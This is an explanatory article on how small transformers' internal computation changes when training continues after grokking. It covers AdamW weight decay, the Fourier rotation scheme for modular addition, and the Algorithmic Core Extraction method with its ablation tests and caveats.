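# What happens inside transformers when training continues after they have generalised, and how weight decay changes it

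## Transformers, weight decay and delayed generalisation

Post-generalisation training is training that continues after a neural network has reached high accuracy on inputs it never trained on. The network's answers may barely change during this time, but its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an answer, keep changing. This is partly because of weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the network still makes mistakes.

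After a model has learned a rule, more training could leave its internals alone, simplify them or complicate them. A network that makes no errors leaves training little to correct, so its internals might barely change. Weight decay discourages large weights, so it might remove whatever the network does not need. However, Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that the learned computation in a few small transformers spread over more dimensions as weight decay continued, and stayed compact when Schiffman switched decay off. Which of these happens matters for explaining how a trained model works, because an explanation that fits the model at one point in training may not fit it later.

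### Inside a small transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or, in most of the experiments below, numbers. It looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. The vectors pass through one or more layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors inside the network are called its activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights change only during training.

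The network's final layer outputs logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, falls as the probability of the correct answer rises. The loss can therefore keep falling after every prediction is correct, because the probabilities of the correct answers can still increase.

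Training accuracy is the fraction of training examples that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the fraction it gets right among examples held back from training. A network can reach 100% training accuracy by memorising the training examples, but high test accuracy requires learning a rule that also works on the held-back examples.

### AdamW and the decay timescale

Most of the experiments on this subject use an optimiser called AdamW. At each step the optimiser computes the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and updates two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square:

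m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes each weight w:

w ← (1 − ηω)w − ηm / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old values fade from the averages, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The formulas leave out a correction that matters only early in training. Weight decay is the factor 1 − ηω, and the coefficient ω sets its strength. When ω = 0, the factor is 1 and AdamW becomes the older optimiser Adam. As *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out, decay enters this update only through the product ηω, so doubling the learning rate also doubles the shrinkage per step.

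The decay in AdamW is "decoupled", meaning that it multiplies each weight directly by 1 − ηω instead of acting through the gradient. An older method adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent but not for Adam. In Adam, the penalty's gradient passes through m and v and is divided by √v, so weights with large gradients shrink by a smaller fraction than weights with small ones. Decoupled decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

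If decay acted alone, n steps would multiply a weight by (1 − ηω)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−ηωn). The weight would fall to about 37% of its original size after 1/(ηω) steps, which is called the decay timescale. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and ω = 1, each step would multiply the weight by 0.999, and the timescale would be 1,000 steps. Less than 1% of the original weight would remain after 5,000 steps, and less than 0.005% after 10,000. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical ω for training large language models. At the same learning rate, the timescale would then be 10,000 steps.

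Weight decay never acts alone, because the gradient keeps adding to the weights. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) showed that the weights AdamW produces are a moving average of past updates. Recent updates count most, and the timescale 1/(ηω) sets how far back the average reaches. Ten timescales after a network has generalised, almost nothing of the weights it had then survives directly. Newer updates have replaced them, and may or may not have rebuilt the same computation.

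### Modular addition and its modes

The standard test bed is modular addition, in which the network is given two whole numbers a and b below some number p, usually a prime, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, call one-layer transformers on this task the most widely studied setting for delayed generalisation in transformers. The task is attractive because people can work out what a good solution looks like and then check whether the network has found it.

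The solution that transformers find uses rotations. Pick a whole-number frequency k and place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of p do. The score for a candidate answer c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which equals 1 when c is the correct answer and, for a prime p, is smaller for every other candidate. One such frequency is a mode. It takes two dimensions, because a point on a circle needs both a cosine and a sine.

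With p = 5, the whole calculation fits in a small table. Let a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, so the correct answer is 7 mod 5 = 2.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The network picks the right answer with either mode alone. The margin is the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. For the closest wrong answers, it is 0.69 with one mode and 2.5 with both, or 1.25 if we halve the sum for a fair comparison. Each mode gives different wrong answers scores close to the correct one's, and adding the modes cancels some of these errors.

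For p = 5, the only modes are k = 1 and k = 2, because k = 3 and k = 4 give the same cosines as k = 2 and k = 1 respectively. Any odd p has (p − 1)/2 modes, so there are 26 for p = 53 and 56 for p = 113. Schiffman notes that the task requires only one.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113 and found this scheme in its weights. The embedding table turns a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The attention and MLP layers multiply these, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines, to obtain the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The output matrix compares that angle with the angle of every candidate c and adds the scores across frequencies.

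Their network used five of the 56 available frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but at p = 113 some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores leaves it near zero while the correct answer gets 2. Four more runs of the same set-up used three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between runs.

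Interventions by Nanda and colleagues provide strong evidence that the network relies on these modes. Five modes take up ten directions in the 512-dimensional MLP activations. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than a uniform guess over 113 answers.

### Grokking in three stages

Networks trained on this task often memorise first and generalise much later, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 and named grokking. In their main run, Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ω = 1, which gives the decay timescale of 1,000 steps worked out above. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch (one pass through the training data). Training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy stayed low until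 roughly epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

Accuracy shows only the jump, so the researchers also tracked how much the network depended on the five frequencies it ended up using. They deleted those frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs, which they called the excluded loss. The deletion barely raises the loss if the network has only memorised the pairs, but raises it sharply if the network applies the rule. They also measured the loss when keeping only the five frequencies, which they called the restricted loss. These measures divide the run into three stages.

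During memorisation, which lasts until about epoch 1,400, the network fits the training pairs without using the frequencies of the final solution. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss both stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall as the network gradually moves from its memorised answers to the rotation scheme. The sum of squared weights also falls. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution disappears, the sum of squared weights drops sharply and test loss suddenly falls. Test accuracy therefore jumps after the network has already built the rule, when the memorised answers stop interfering with it.

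A network can therefore change a good deal internally while its loss stays flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured this in 20 runs of a simpler network, with one hidden layer, on addition modulo 31. Over a window they had fixed in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Their update rule takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so continued movement is more likely than under plain gradient descent. Their window also covers the approach to generalisation but not the time after it.

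Nanda and colleagues trained their model for 40,000 epochs. Their plots show the last 26,000, nearly two thirds of the run and 26 decay timescales, as "a final stable phase". That label was reasonable for a paper about how generalisation arises, but stability is not guaranteed, since some models generalise and later fail on new inputs (anti-grokking).

Researchers disagree about whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) names weight decay as the dominant factor. But in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) got small networks to grok without weight decay (ω = 0), and while the weights were growing, by replacing the softmax with a function less prone to rounding errors. They still call weight decay the most reliable way to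 induce grokking.

### The expectation of a sparse solution

The cleanup stage encouraged the simple view that weight decay removes what the network doesn't need and leaves a sparse solution. Nanda and colleagues argued that the rotation scheme solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so decay pushes the network to drop the memorised answers and keep the scheme. During cleanup, the embedding and output weights also became concentrated on fewer frequencies. When the researchers deleted everything from the final network's logits except the components at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

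Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed in *Omnigrok* that networks generalise when the overall size of their weights lies within a certain range. A network that starts above that range first memorises its training data. Weight decay then shrinks the weights exponentially, so the delay before the network generalises should be inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. They found this relation in a small artificial regression task when they started the network with unusually large weights.

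The 2023 evidence shows weight decay removing a memorised solution that competes with a general one. It does not show what decay does to the general solution once the memorised one has gone, so it does not establish that further decay would keep the general solution sparse or trim it. At that stage, the argument from small weights gives no obvious reason to expect few modes rather than many.

In an appendix that hints in the other direction, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with two alternatives. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs at two of the three strengths they tried. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours setting many of them to exactly zero, never produced it. They guessed that weight decay and dropout both push a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the rotation scheme requires,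 while the absolute-size penalty concentrates it in a few. Their guess concerned only neurons, and the networks they trained with weight decay ended up with only a handful of frequencies. But if weight decay does spread computation over neurons, it could conceivably spread it over modes too, given enough time.

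## How to count the dimensions a computation uses

To test whether weight decay spreads a computation out or trims it, we need to count the dimensions the computation uses. Nanda and colleagues could count frequencies because they had already worked out the rotation scheme, but that approach doesn't work when the algorithm is unknown. Schiffman introduced Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), which doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It aims to isolate a core, a subspace of one layer's activations that preserves the network's performance when kept alone and destroys it when removed. A subspace is a flat slice of a larger space, such as a plane inside a 64-dimensional space, and its dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to span it.

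### Algorithmic Core Extraction

ACE combines how much the activations vary with how strongly the outputs depend on them. Running N inputs through the network gives N activation vectors at a layer with D activations. Subtracting their average from each vector and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix H with N rows and D columns. A direction is active if the rows of H differ a lot along it.

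The next step is to choose K outputs that matter for the task, such as the logits. For each input, the Jacobian is a K × D table of how fast each output changes with each activation. Stacking the N tables gives a matrix J with NK rows and D columns. A direction is relevant if moving the activations along it changes the outputs.

ACE multiplies the two matrices and takes the singular value decomposition of the product:

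HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

Each entry of HJᵀ estimates how much one output at one input would change if we shifted the activations there by the difference between some input's activations and the average. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns and sorts them by strength. The strengths, called singular values, are the diagonal entries of Σ.

The columns of U are patterns over inputs, and multiplying Hᵀ by the first r of them converts them into directions in activation space. Each resulting vector is a weighted sum of the activation vectors, with weights from one column of U. These r vectors span the candidate core. Replacing them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space gives the columns of a matrix Q, and P = QQᵀ then projects any activation vector h onto the core.

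For example, suppose the values along three directions are statistically independent. The first typically varies by 10 but has no effect on the output. The second would change the output by 5 per unit but never varies. The third typically varies by 2 and changes the output by 3 per unit. Multiplying each direction's variation by its effect gives 0, 0 and 6, so ACE returns only the third direction, although the first varies five times as much.

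Two ablations, in which we delete part of the activations and let the network finish its calculation, then test the candidate:

keep: h → Ph

remove: h → h − Ph

The idea comes from control theory, which studies systems with a hidden internal state, such as an aircraft's autopilot. Some internal states are unreachable, meaning no input affects them, and some are unobservable, meaning they don't affect the outputs. Rudolf Kalman showed in the 1960s that only states that are both reachable and observable contribute to a linear system's behaviour. Deleting the rest leaves the smallest system with the same behaviour, which is unique up to a change of coordinates. Schiffman applies this principle to transformers, which are not linear, so Kalman's result is not guaranteed to hold for them.

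Engineers had already extended the principle to nonlinear systems. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) applied the same decomposition to simulations of fluid flow, where disturbances that account for little of the variance can strongly affect what happens later. For states with a Gaussian distribution, they proved that the squared error from dropping directions is at most a constant times the sum of the squared singular values dropped. Their result uses a slanted projection whose angle depends on the gradients. ACE keeps the same subspace but projects onto it at right angles, and the result does not show that this loses as little. The ablations therefore have to show that a core works. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), an earlier proposal for neural networks, also combines variance with effect on later computation. It describes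 dropping directions with almost no variance and scaling the others by their importance to the next layer.

### Sufficient and necessary dimension

ACE gives an ordered list of directions but doesn't determine how many belong to the core. We can add directions in order until they account for a fixed share, say 99%, of the sum of squared singular values, which Schiffman calls the energy. We can also repeat the ablations with the first direction, the first two, and so on. The sufficient dimension is the smallest number of leading directions that preserves accuracy when we keep only those. The necessary dimension is the smallest number of leading directions whose removal brings accuracy to near chance.

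The two can differ widely. Suppose a network must answer yes or no, and each of three axes in its activations carries a copy of the answer, positive for yes and negative for no. The next layer takes a vote among the axes that are not zero. Take the three axes, in order, as the list of directions:

| Axes in the set | Keep only these | Remove these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct |
| 1 and 2 | correct | correct |
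| 1, 2 and 3 | correct | chance |

The sufficient dimension is 1 and the necessary dimension is 3. The gap between them measures redundancy. The three axes are necessary only as a set, because the network still works without any one of them.

The copies must also vary separately, for instance by changing size independently from input to input. If all three numbers were always equal, every activation would lie on the line through (1, 1, 1). ACE would return that single direction, and removing it would delete all three copies at once, so both dimensions would be 1. Modes in modular addition vary separately because cosines at different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of sums. If there were three modes and any one of them gave the right answer, the sufficient dimension would be 2, and erasing every trace of the answer would require removing all six dimensions.

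For the modular-addition models, Schiffman counts a set of directions as sufficient if keeping only those directions leaves accuracy within 0.001 of the full network's. The set counts as necessary if removing it brings accuracy down to 2/53, about 3.8%, which is twice the accuracy of guessing among 53 answers. The reported core dimension is the largest of the sufficient dimension, the necessary dimension and the number of directions that hold 99% of the energy. The core dimension can therefore grow while the sufficient dimension stays the same.

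### A test on a Markov chain

Schiffman first tried ACE on a task with a known answer, which was to predict the next state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain has four states in a ring, and at each step it stays where it is with probability 0.75 or moves to the next state in the ring with probability 0.25. The best strategy is to predict that it stays, which is right 75% of the time. Predicting one fixed state every time is right 25% of the time.

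Three one-layer transformers, trained without weight decay from different random starting weights, each reached an accuracy of 0.748. Their hidden states had 64 dimensions, but in each network the three leading directions held 99.9% of the energy. Keeping only those three directions left accuracy at 0.748, and removing them lowered it to between 0.237 and 0.261. This matches the number of dimensions expected, because four probabilities that add up to 1 have only three free values.

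The three cores lay in almost entirely different parts of the 64-dimensional space. Their overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.03. Two randomly chosen three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 0.05 on average, so a value this low is not very surprising. But the activations inside the cores matched closely. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sums of two networks' activations that correlate most strongly on the same inputs, then the next best pair, and so on. For each pair of networks, the first two correlations were 0.999, and the third was between 0.927 and 0.958.

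High correlations alone would be weak evidence, because the controls produced them too. In a larger set of twelve networks, random three-dimensional subspaces gave first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. ACE applied to untrained networks gave 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third correlation clearly separated the cases, at 0.95 for trained cores, 0.45 for untrained networks and 0.16 for random subspaces. When Schiffman instead picked the three directions that correlated best across networks, they were neither sufficient nor necessary for the task, so two networks can share a signal that neither needs.

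The ablations gave stronger evidence. Removing the three core directions reduced accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.27 in all twelve networks, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 0.75.

Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts the next core state from the current one. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches and rotates its inputs, were 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5, almost exactly matching the chain's. This match is weaker evidence than it may appear that the networks had learned the chain's dynamics. The chain generated the sequences used for the fit, so any clean three-dimensional code for the current state would give the same eigenvalues.

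### Other ways to count dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance alone. It would match ACE if the outputs were equally sensitive to every direction. On the Markov task, the top three directions from the two methods span nearly the same subspace, with an overlap above 0.99, but the dimension counts differ. The first three principal components hold only 89% of the variance, and reaching 99.9% takes 43 to 46. ACE reaches 99.9% of its energy with three or four directions, close to the three that the computation needs.

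The rank of a weight matrix counts the directions the matrix can pass on, whether or not the network uses them. A randomly initialised 128 × 128 matrix has rank 128 before training. Rank can still limit how many relevant directions ACE finds. If the outputs depend linearly on the layer, ACE can find at most as many relevant directions as there are independent outputs.

Counting Fourier frequencies is closer to counting core dimensions, since each frequency uses two dimensions. But it only works for tasks that can be described in terms of frequencies, and a frequency can appear in the weights without affecting the answer. When several frequencies are redundant, the count also exceeds the number the network needs to answer correctly.

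A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts some quantity from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Schiffman found such a case in six language models on a task called indirect object identification, where the models must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the position of the repeated name, a single direction predicted the right answer almost perfectly on new sentences. Shifting the activations along that direction did not reliably change which name the model gave the higher probability. Reversing the answer in all six models required a second shift, along the difference between the two names. Conversely, a bracket-counting experiment covered below suggests that a computation can keep working while one particular quantity becomes harder for a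 probe to read.

### When changing a subspace misleads

An intervention can produce the expected answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden values,

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

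We can run the network on x = 1 and replace the component of its activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) with that from a run on x = 5. The average of h₁ and h₂ is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to both values and changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). Because the patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, even though the information normally travels through h₃.

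Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task with Mary and John. They searched one MLP layer for the direction that, when patched, most favoured the wrong name. Patching it cut the right name's lead by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the same three patches had similar effects (140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%). They argue that subspaces there are less prone to the illusion because no earlier part of the network can bypass that total.

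Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that "illusion" is the wrong word. They applied the same test to h₃, which everyone agrees is a good direction in the toy network. Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5, but removing the part that cannot affect the output lowers the result to 1.8, so the test rejects this direction too. They also considered the GPT-2 result weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

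The objection to the toy network is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves call its labels artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because if the information normally passed through that MLP layer, patching the whole layer should have moved the answer in the same direction.

Schiffman cites the illusion as a reason to rely on ablations, although an ablation is itself an intervention. ACE has some protection against the illusion because it ranks directions without using ablation results, so it does not select them for producing the desired answer. Each core direction is also a weighted sum of real activations. In the toy network, ACE would return (1, 0, 1), the line on which all real activations lie, and keeping or removing that direction could not switch on h₂.

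The ablations can still create combinations of activations that no input produces. If the activations for a mode lie on a circle, removing one of the two coordinates moves points inside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all pushed activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it makes the results misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, which can happen even when the output looks right.

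Researchers can check how far an intervention shifts a model's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after interventions on the language model Gemma 3, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means an identical direction. Patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next restored none, although the activations there had shifted by a similar amount.

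In the Markov networks, removing a core deletes close to 89% of the variance, whereas removing a random three-dimensional subspace deletes about 5% on average. The random control matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the disturbance, so it cannot rule out that the network broke only because the disturbance was large. The keep ablation helps address this, since the network works perfectly well on the core alone.

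### Order and thresholds

Both dimensions depend on the order in which we add or remove directions. Schiffman tested this on the modular-addition models at epoch 2,000, using the same 53-dimensional space each time:

| Order of directions | Sufficient dimension | Necessary dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 10 | 18 |
| Random (average of 50 orders) | 44 | 49 |
| ACE reversed | 51 | 53 |

ACE's order needs far fewer dimensions than the alternatives, but it may not be the best possible. Another order might reach either threshold with fewer still, so 10 and 18 are upper limits on the dimensions of the smallest subspaces that would pass the two tests.

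The counts also apply to only one place in the network. In the Mary and John task, cores of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final token were enough to preserve the answer, but removing them left the behaviour largely intact in all six language models. Schiffman had to remove cores at two places to bring performance near chance. Finding that a computation needs only a few dimensions at one layer therefore does not show whether the network has copies elsewhere, and if the behaviour survives the removal of a core, that may only mean the network has another route.

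The modular-addition experiment has 53 possible answers and a linear output step, so at most 53 of ACE's singular values can differ from zero. Yet 30% of the core dimensions measured after epoch 7,000 exceed 53, and the highest is 68. Directions beyond the 53rd have no measured relevance to the answer and are counted only because the ablations had not yet met their thresholds. This can happen because ACE uses a right-angled projection, which can leave part of the signal behind even after removing all 53 relevant directions. Removing them with the slanted projection that Otto and colleagues use would leave the logits constant. Some of the excess above 53 may therefore come from how ACE removes directions rather than from extra copies of the computation.

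## Modular addition: the core grows under weight decay and stays compact without it

Nanda and colleagues (2023) left open what weight decay does to the rotation scheme after the memorised answers are gone. To test this, Schiffman let three networks generalise, then continued training copies of each with and without decay. The core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with decay and stayed compact without it.

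### One network, two continuations

Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations on addition modulo 53, using half of the 2,809 pairs of numbers below 53. The networks started from different random weights but shared the same training-test split. Schiffman used dropout of 0.1 and the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and ω = 1, which gives a decay timescale of 1,000 steps.

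Each step used up to 512 pairs, so one pass through the roughly 1,400 training pairs took three steps. All three networks had reached perfect test accuracy by epoch 800. At epoch 900 Schiffman duplicated each network, kept ω = 1 in one copy, set ω = 0 in the other, and trained both to epoch 20,000, leaving dropout on.

| Point in the run | Epoch | Steps | Decay timescales since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
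| All three networks generalise | 800 | 2,400 | |
| Split into two copies | 900 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Test of different direction orders | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.3 |
| Some core dimensions above 53 from here on | 7,000 | 21,000 | 18.3 |
| End of training | 20,000 | 60,000 | 57.3 |

The two copies began with identical weights, so the difference between them cannot come from which modes a network happened to learn first. They do differ in how much of those starting weights could remain. Almost nothing is left of them after 57 timescales of decay, whereas they could persist in the copy without decay.

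### More dimensions to remove, no more to keep

In the copies with weight decay, the necessary dimension rose sharply while the sufficient dimension stayed about the same, so the growth did not come from the task needing more dimensions. Redundant copies of an answer produce this same pattern.

Most of the growth came after epoch 2,000. At that point the sufficient dimension was 10 and the necessary dimension was 18, not far from the 15 or so dimensions at generalisation. Schiffman's shorter runs ended there, so someone who saw only those runs could reasonably have concluded that the network settles into a compact solution.

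Schiffman compared ACE's order of directions with random and reversed orders only at epoch 2,000, when ACE's order was clearly better. Late in training, many modes may have similar strengths, which would make them harder for ACE to rank, and a worse order would raise the necessary dimension even if the network had not changed. The sufficient dimension stayed stable, which counts against this explanation because a worse order should have raised it too. Repeating the comparison at epoch 20,000 would show whether ACE's order was still better.

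### Reading modes from a shift operator

A dimension count does not reveal what the extra dimensions contain. To find out whether they held rotations, Schiffman looked at how the second layer's code for the answer changes when the answer goes up by one. For each answer c, Schiffman averaged the core activations over all test pairs whose sum is c modulo 53, then centred these averages, which gives one vector r_c per answer. The shift operator is the matrix A that comes closest to satisfying

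r_(c+1) = A r_c

for every answer, with 52 leading back to 0.

If the network uses the mode with frequency k, then r_c contains the point (cos 2πkc/53, sin 2πkc/53), and adding 1 to c rotates that point by the angle θ = 2πk/53. A matrix that rotates a plane by θ has eigenvalues cos θ ± i sin θ. Both lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and their angles, ±θ, give the frequency. In the p = 5 example, the point for k = 1 rotates by 72 degrees and the eigenvalues are 0.31 ± 0.95i, while the point for k = 2 rotates by 144 degrees and the eigenvalues are −0.81 ± 0.59i.

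An eigenvalue inside the unit circle describes a pattern that shrinks with every shift. If the eigenvalue's size were 0.9, less than 0.4% of the pattern would remain after 53 shifts, when the code should be back where it started. A clean cycle therefore needs eigenvalues on the circle.

The eigenvalues were scattered inside the circle before the networks generalised, and moved onto it at generalisation. The fit does not assume that the code rotates, so this is good evidence that ACE had found the rotation scheme. Each network already had more than the one mode that the task requires, and the three networks had different sets.

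Schiffman counted modes over the rest of training by taking the eigenvalues close to the circle, rounding each angle to the nearest multiple of 2π/53, and counting the distinct frequencies, leaving out zero and treating k and 53 − k as the same. The count rose under continued weight decay, approaching the maximum of 26 by the final epoch, but stayed low and stable without it.

The count includes modes regardless of their strength, so the 26 could be a few strong modes and many weak ones. The criterion for lying on the circle may also be loose. In the latest plots of eigenvalues at generalisation, Schiffman accepts any size within about 0.06 of 1, and a pattern at the lower end of that range would shrink by 96% over a full cycle.

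### What happens at 26 modes

Each mode takes two dimensions, so 26 modes take 52. A core of about 50 dimensions is therefore close to the largest the rotation scheme can fill, and the core stops growing as it nears that limit.

If all 26 modes were equally strong, the code for the answers would lose its circular arrangement. The same happens in the earlier table for p = 5, where some wrong answers score better than others with one mode, but every wrong answer scores −0.50 with both. Likewise, 26 equal modes would place the 53 answers at equal distances from one another, as if each had its own separate label. The network could still produce that code by adding angles, but we could no longer tell this from the code alone.

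Near saturation, the mode count also stops being a test for rotations. The 53 vectors r_c are centred, so they span at most 52 dimensions. If they span all 52, their only linear relation is that they sum to zero. Moving every vector one place along leaves that sum unchanged, so some matrix takes each r_c exactly to r_(c+1), however the vectors are arranged. Applying this matrix 53 times returns every vector to its start, and its eigenvalues include all 26 frequencies, as they would for 53 random vectors that had been centred.

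Schiffman reduces the number of dimensions before fitting, which drops weak directions, so a count near 26 means that almost all of the 52 dimensions carry a noticeable part of the answer. But this largely restates the dimension count, so it isn't separate evidence that the network added rotations. The counts at generalisation are more informative, because 53 random vectors in about 15 dimensions would not rotate cleanly into one another.

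Schiffman also runs a stricter test, fitting the operator on part of the cycle and checking it on the rest. This test cannot confirm a fully saturated operator, because checking even one step requires holding out two neighbouring answers, which leaves at most 50 steps to determine a matrix acting on 52 dimensions.

The core has more than 53 dimensions in 30% of the measurements after epoch 7,000, but these values have little effect on the main result. Even if all of them were at the maximum of 68, capping them at 53 would lower the average over that period by only 4.5 dimensions, so most of the growth from 15 dimensions would remain.

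Schiffman tracked the growth of the core only at modulus 53, so we cannot tell whether growth stopped because the networks ran out of modes or because they reached the number that this amount of weight decay favours. Tracking it at a larger prime would distinguish these explanations. Addition modulo 101, for example, has 50 modes, which would take 100 of the 128 available dimensions. Schiffman trained networks with primes up to 101, but only to measure how long they took to generalise.

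### How well the experiment isolates weight decay

Schiffman changed only ω between identical copies, so weight decay caused the difference between the two branches in these networks. But dropout was on throughout, so the experiment compared decay plus dropout with dropout alone. It shows that dropout is not sufficient to cause the growth, at least at a strength of 0.1. Nobody ran decay without dropout, so the growth may need both. This is a real possibility because Nanda and colleagues guess that dropout also spreads a computation over more neurons.

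Decay could have caused the growth in two ways. Schiffman's explanation, covered in the next section, is that using every mode achieves the required margin with the smallest weights. A less specific explanation is that decay forces the network to keep rebuilding itself, and noise from dropout and random batches introduces new modes as it does. Without decay, the core could stay compact because little in the network changes. Both explanations predict the difference between the branches. A third branch that kept the weights moving without shrinking them would help distinguish the two explanations.

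The training targets may add to this noise. Schiffman pairs the input (a, b) with the targets (b, c), so the target at the first position is b, which a does not determine. If that position was included in the loss, the loss could never get close to zero, and the gradient would have kept disturbing the weights in both branches after every sum was correct.

The evidence comes from three networks trained on one task, with one modulus, one split of the data and one decay strength. The results were consistent across three starting points, so a fluke is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about other settings, which can change the outcome on this task. When Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 with 30% of the pairs, the networks generalised at ω = 5 but never at ω = 1.

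The length of the run also matters. Schiffman's networks had changed little after three timescales. At a weight decay of ω = 0.1, which is typical for large language models, covering the same 57 timescales at this learning rate would take 573,000 steps. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that in practice weights can keep relaxing over much of training, which suggests that many ordinary runs cover only a few timescales.

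### Versions and publication

Schiffman, the sole author, posted the first version of the paper in February 2026. It contained the modular-addition work and the minimum-norm explanation, but its language-model experiments covered only three sizes of GPT-2. Schiffman later added three newer language models and presented the paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rather than in the main conference. The code is public.

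The workshop version reports that the core grows from about 15 to about 60 dimensions, while the latest version puts the final size at about 50. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with a task whose modes account for only 52 dimensions. The latest version also adds much of the information needed to assess the result: separate thresholds for sufficiency and necessity, a comparison with random orders, an explanation of the dimensions above 53, eigenvalue plots for the other two networks, and the fact that dropout stayed on in both branches.

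### Counts in other networks

No independent group appears to have repeated the branching experiment. Other researchers have counted frequencies in networks trained on similar tasks, but mostly at a single point in training.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) supports the saturated end state. Its networks learned to add four numbers modulo 47 and used every available frequency, and one-layer transformers gave similar results modulo 31. Gradient training can therefore reach a solution that uses every frequency, but the paper does not show a network starting with a few and adding the rest. Sums of four numbers may also favour different solutions from sums of two.

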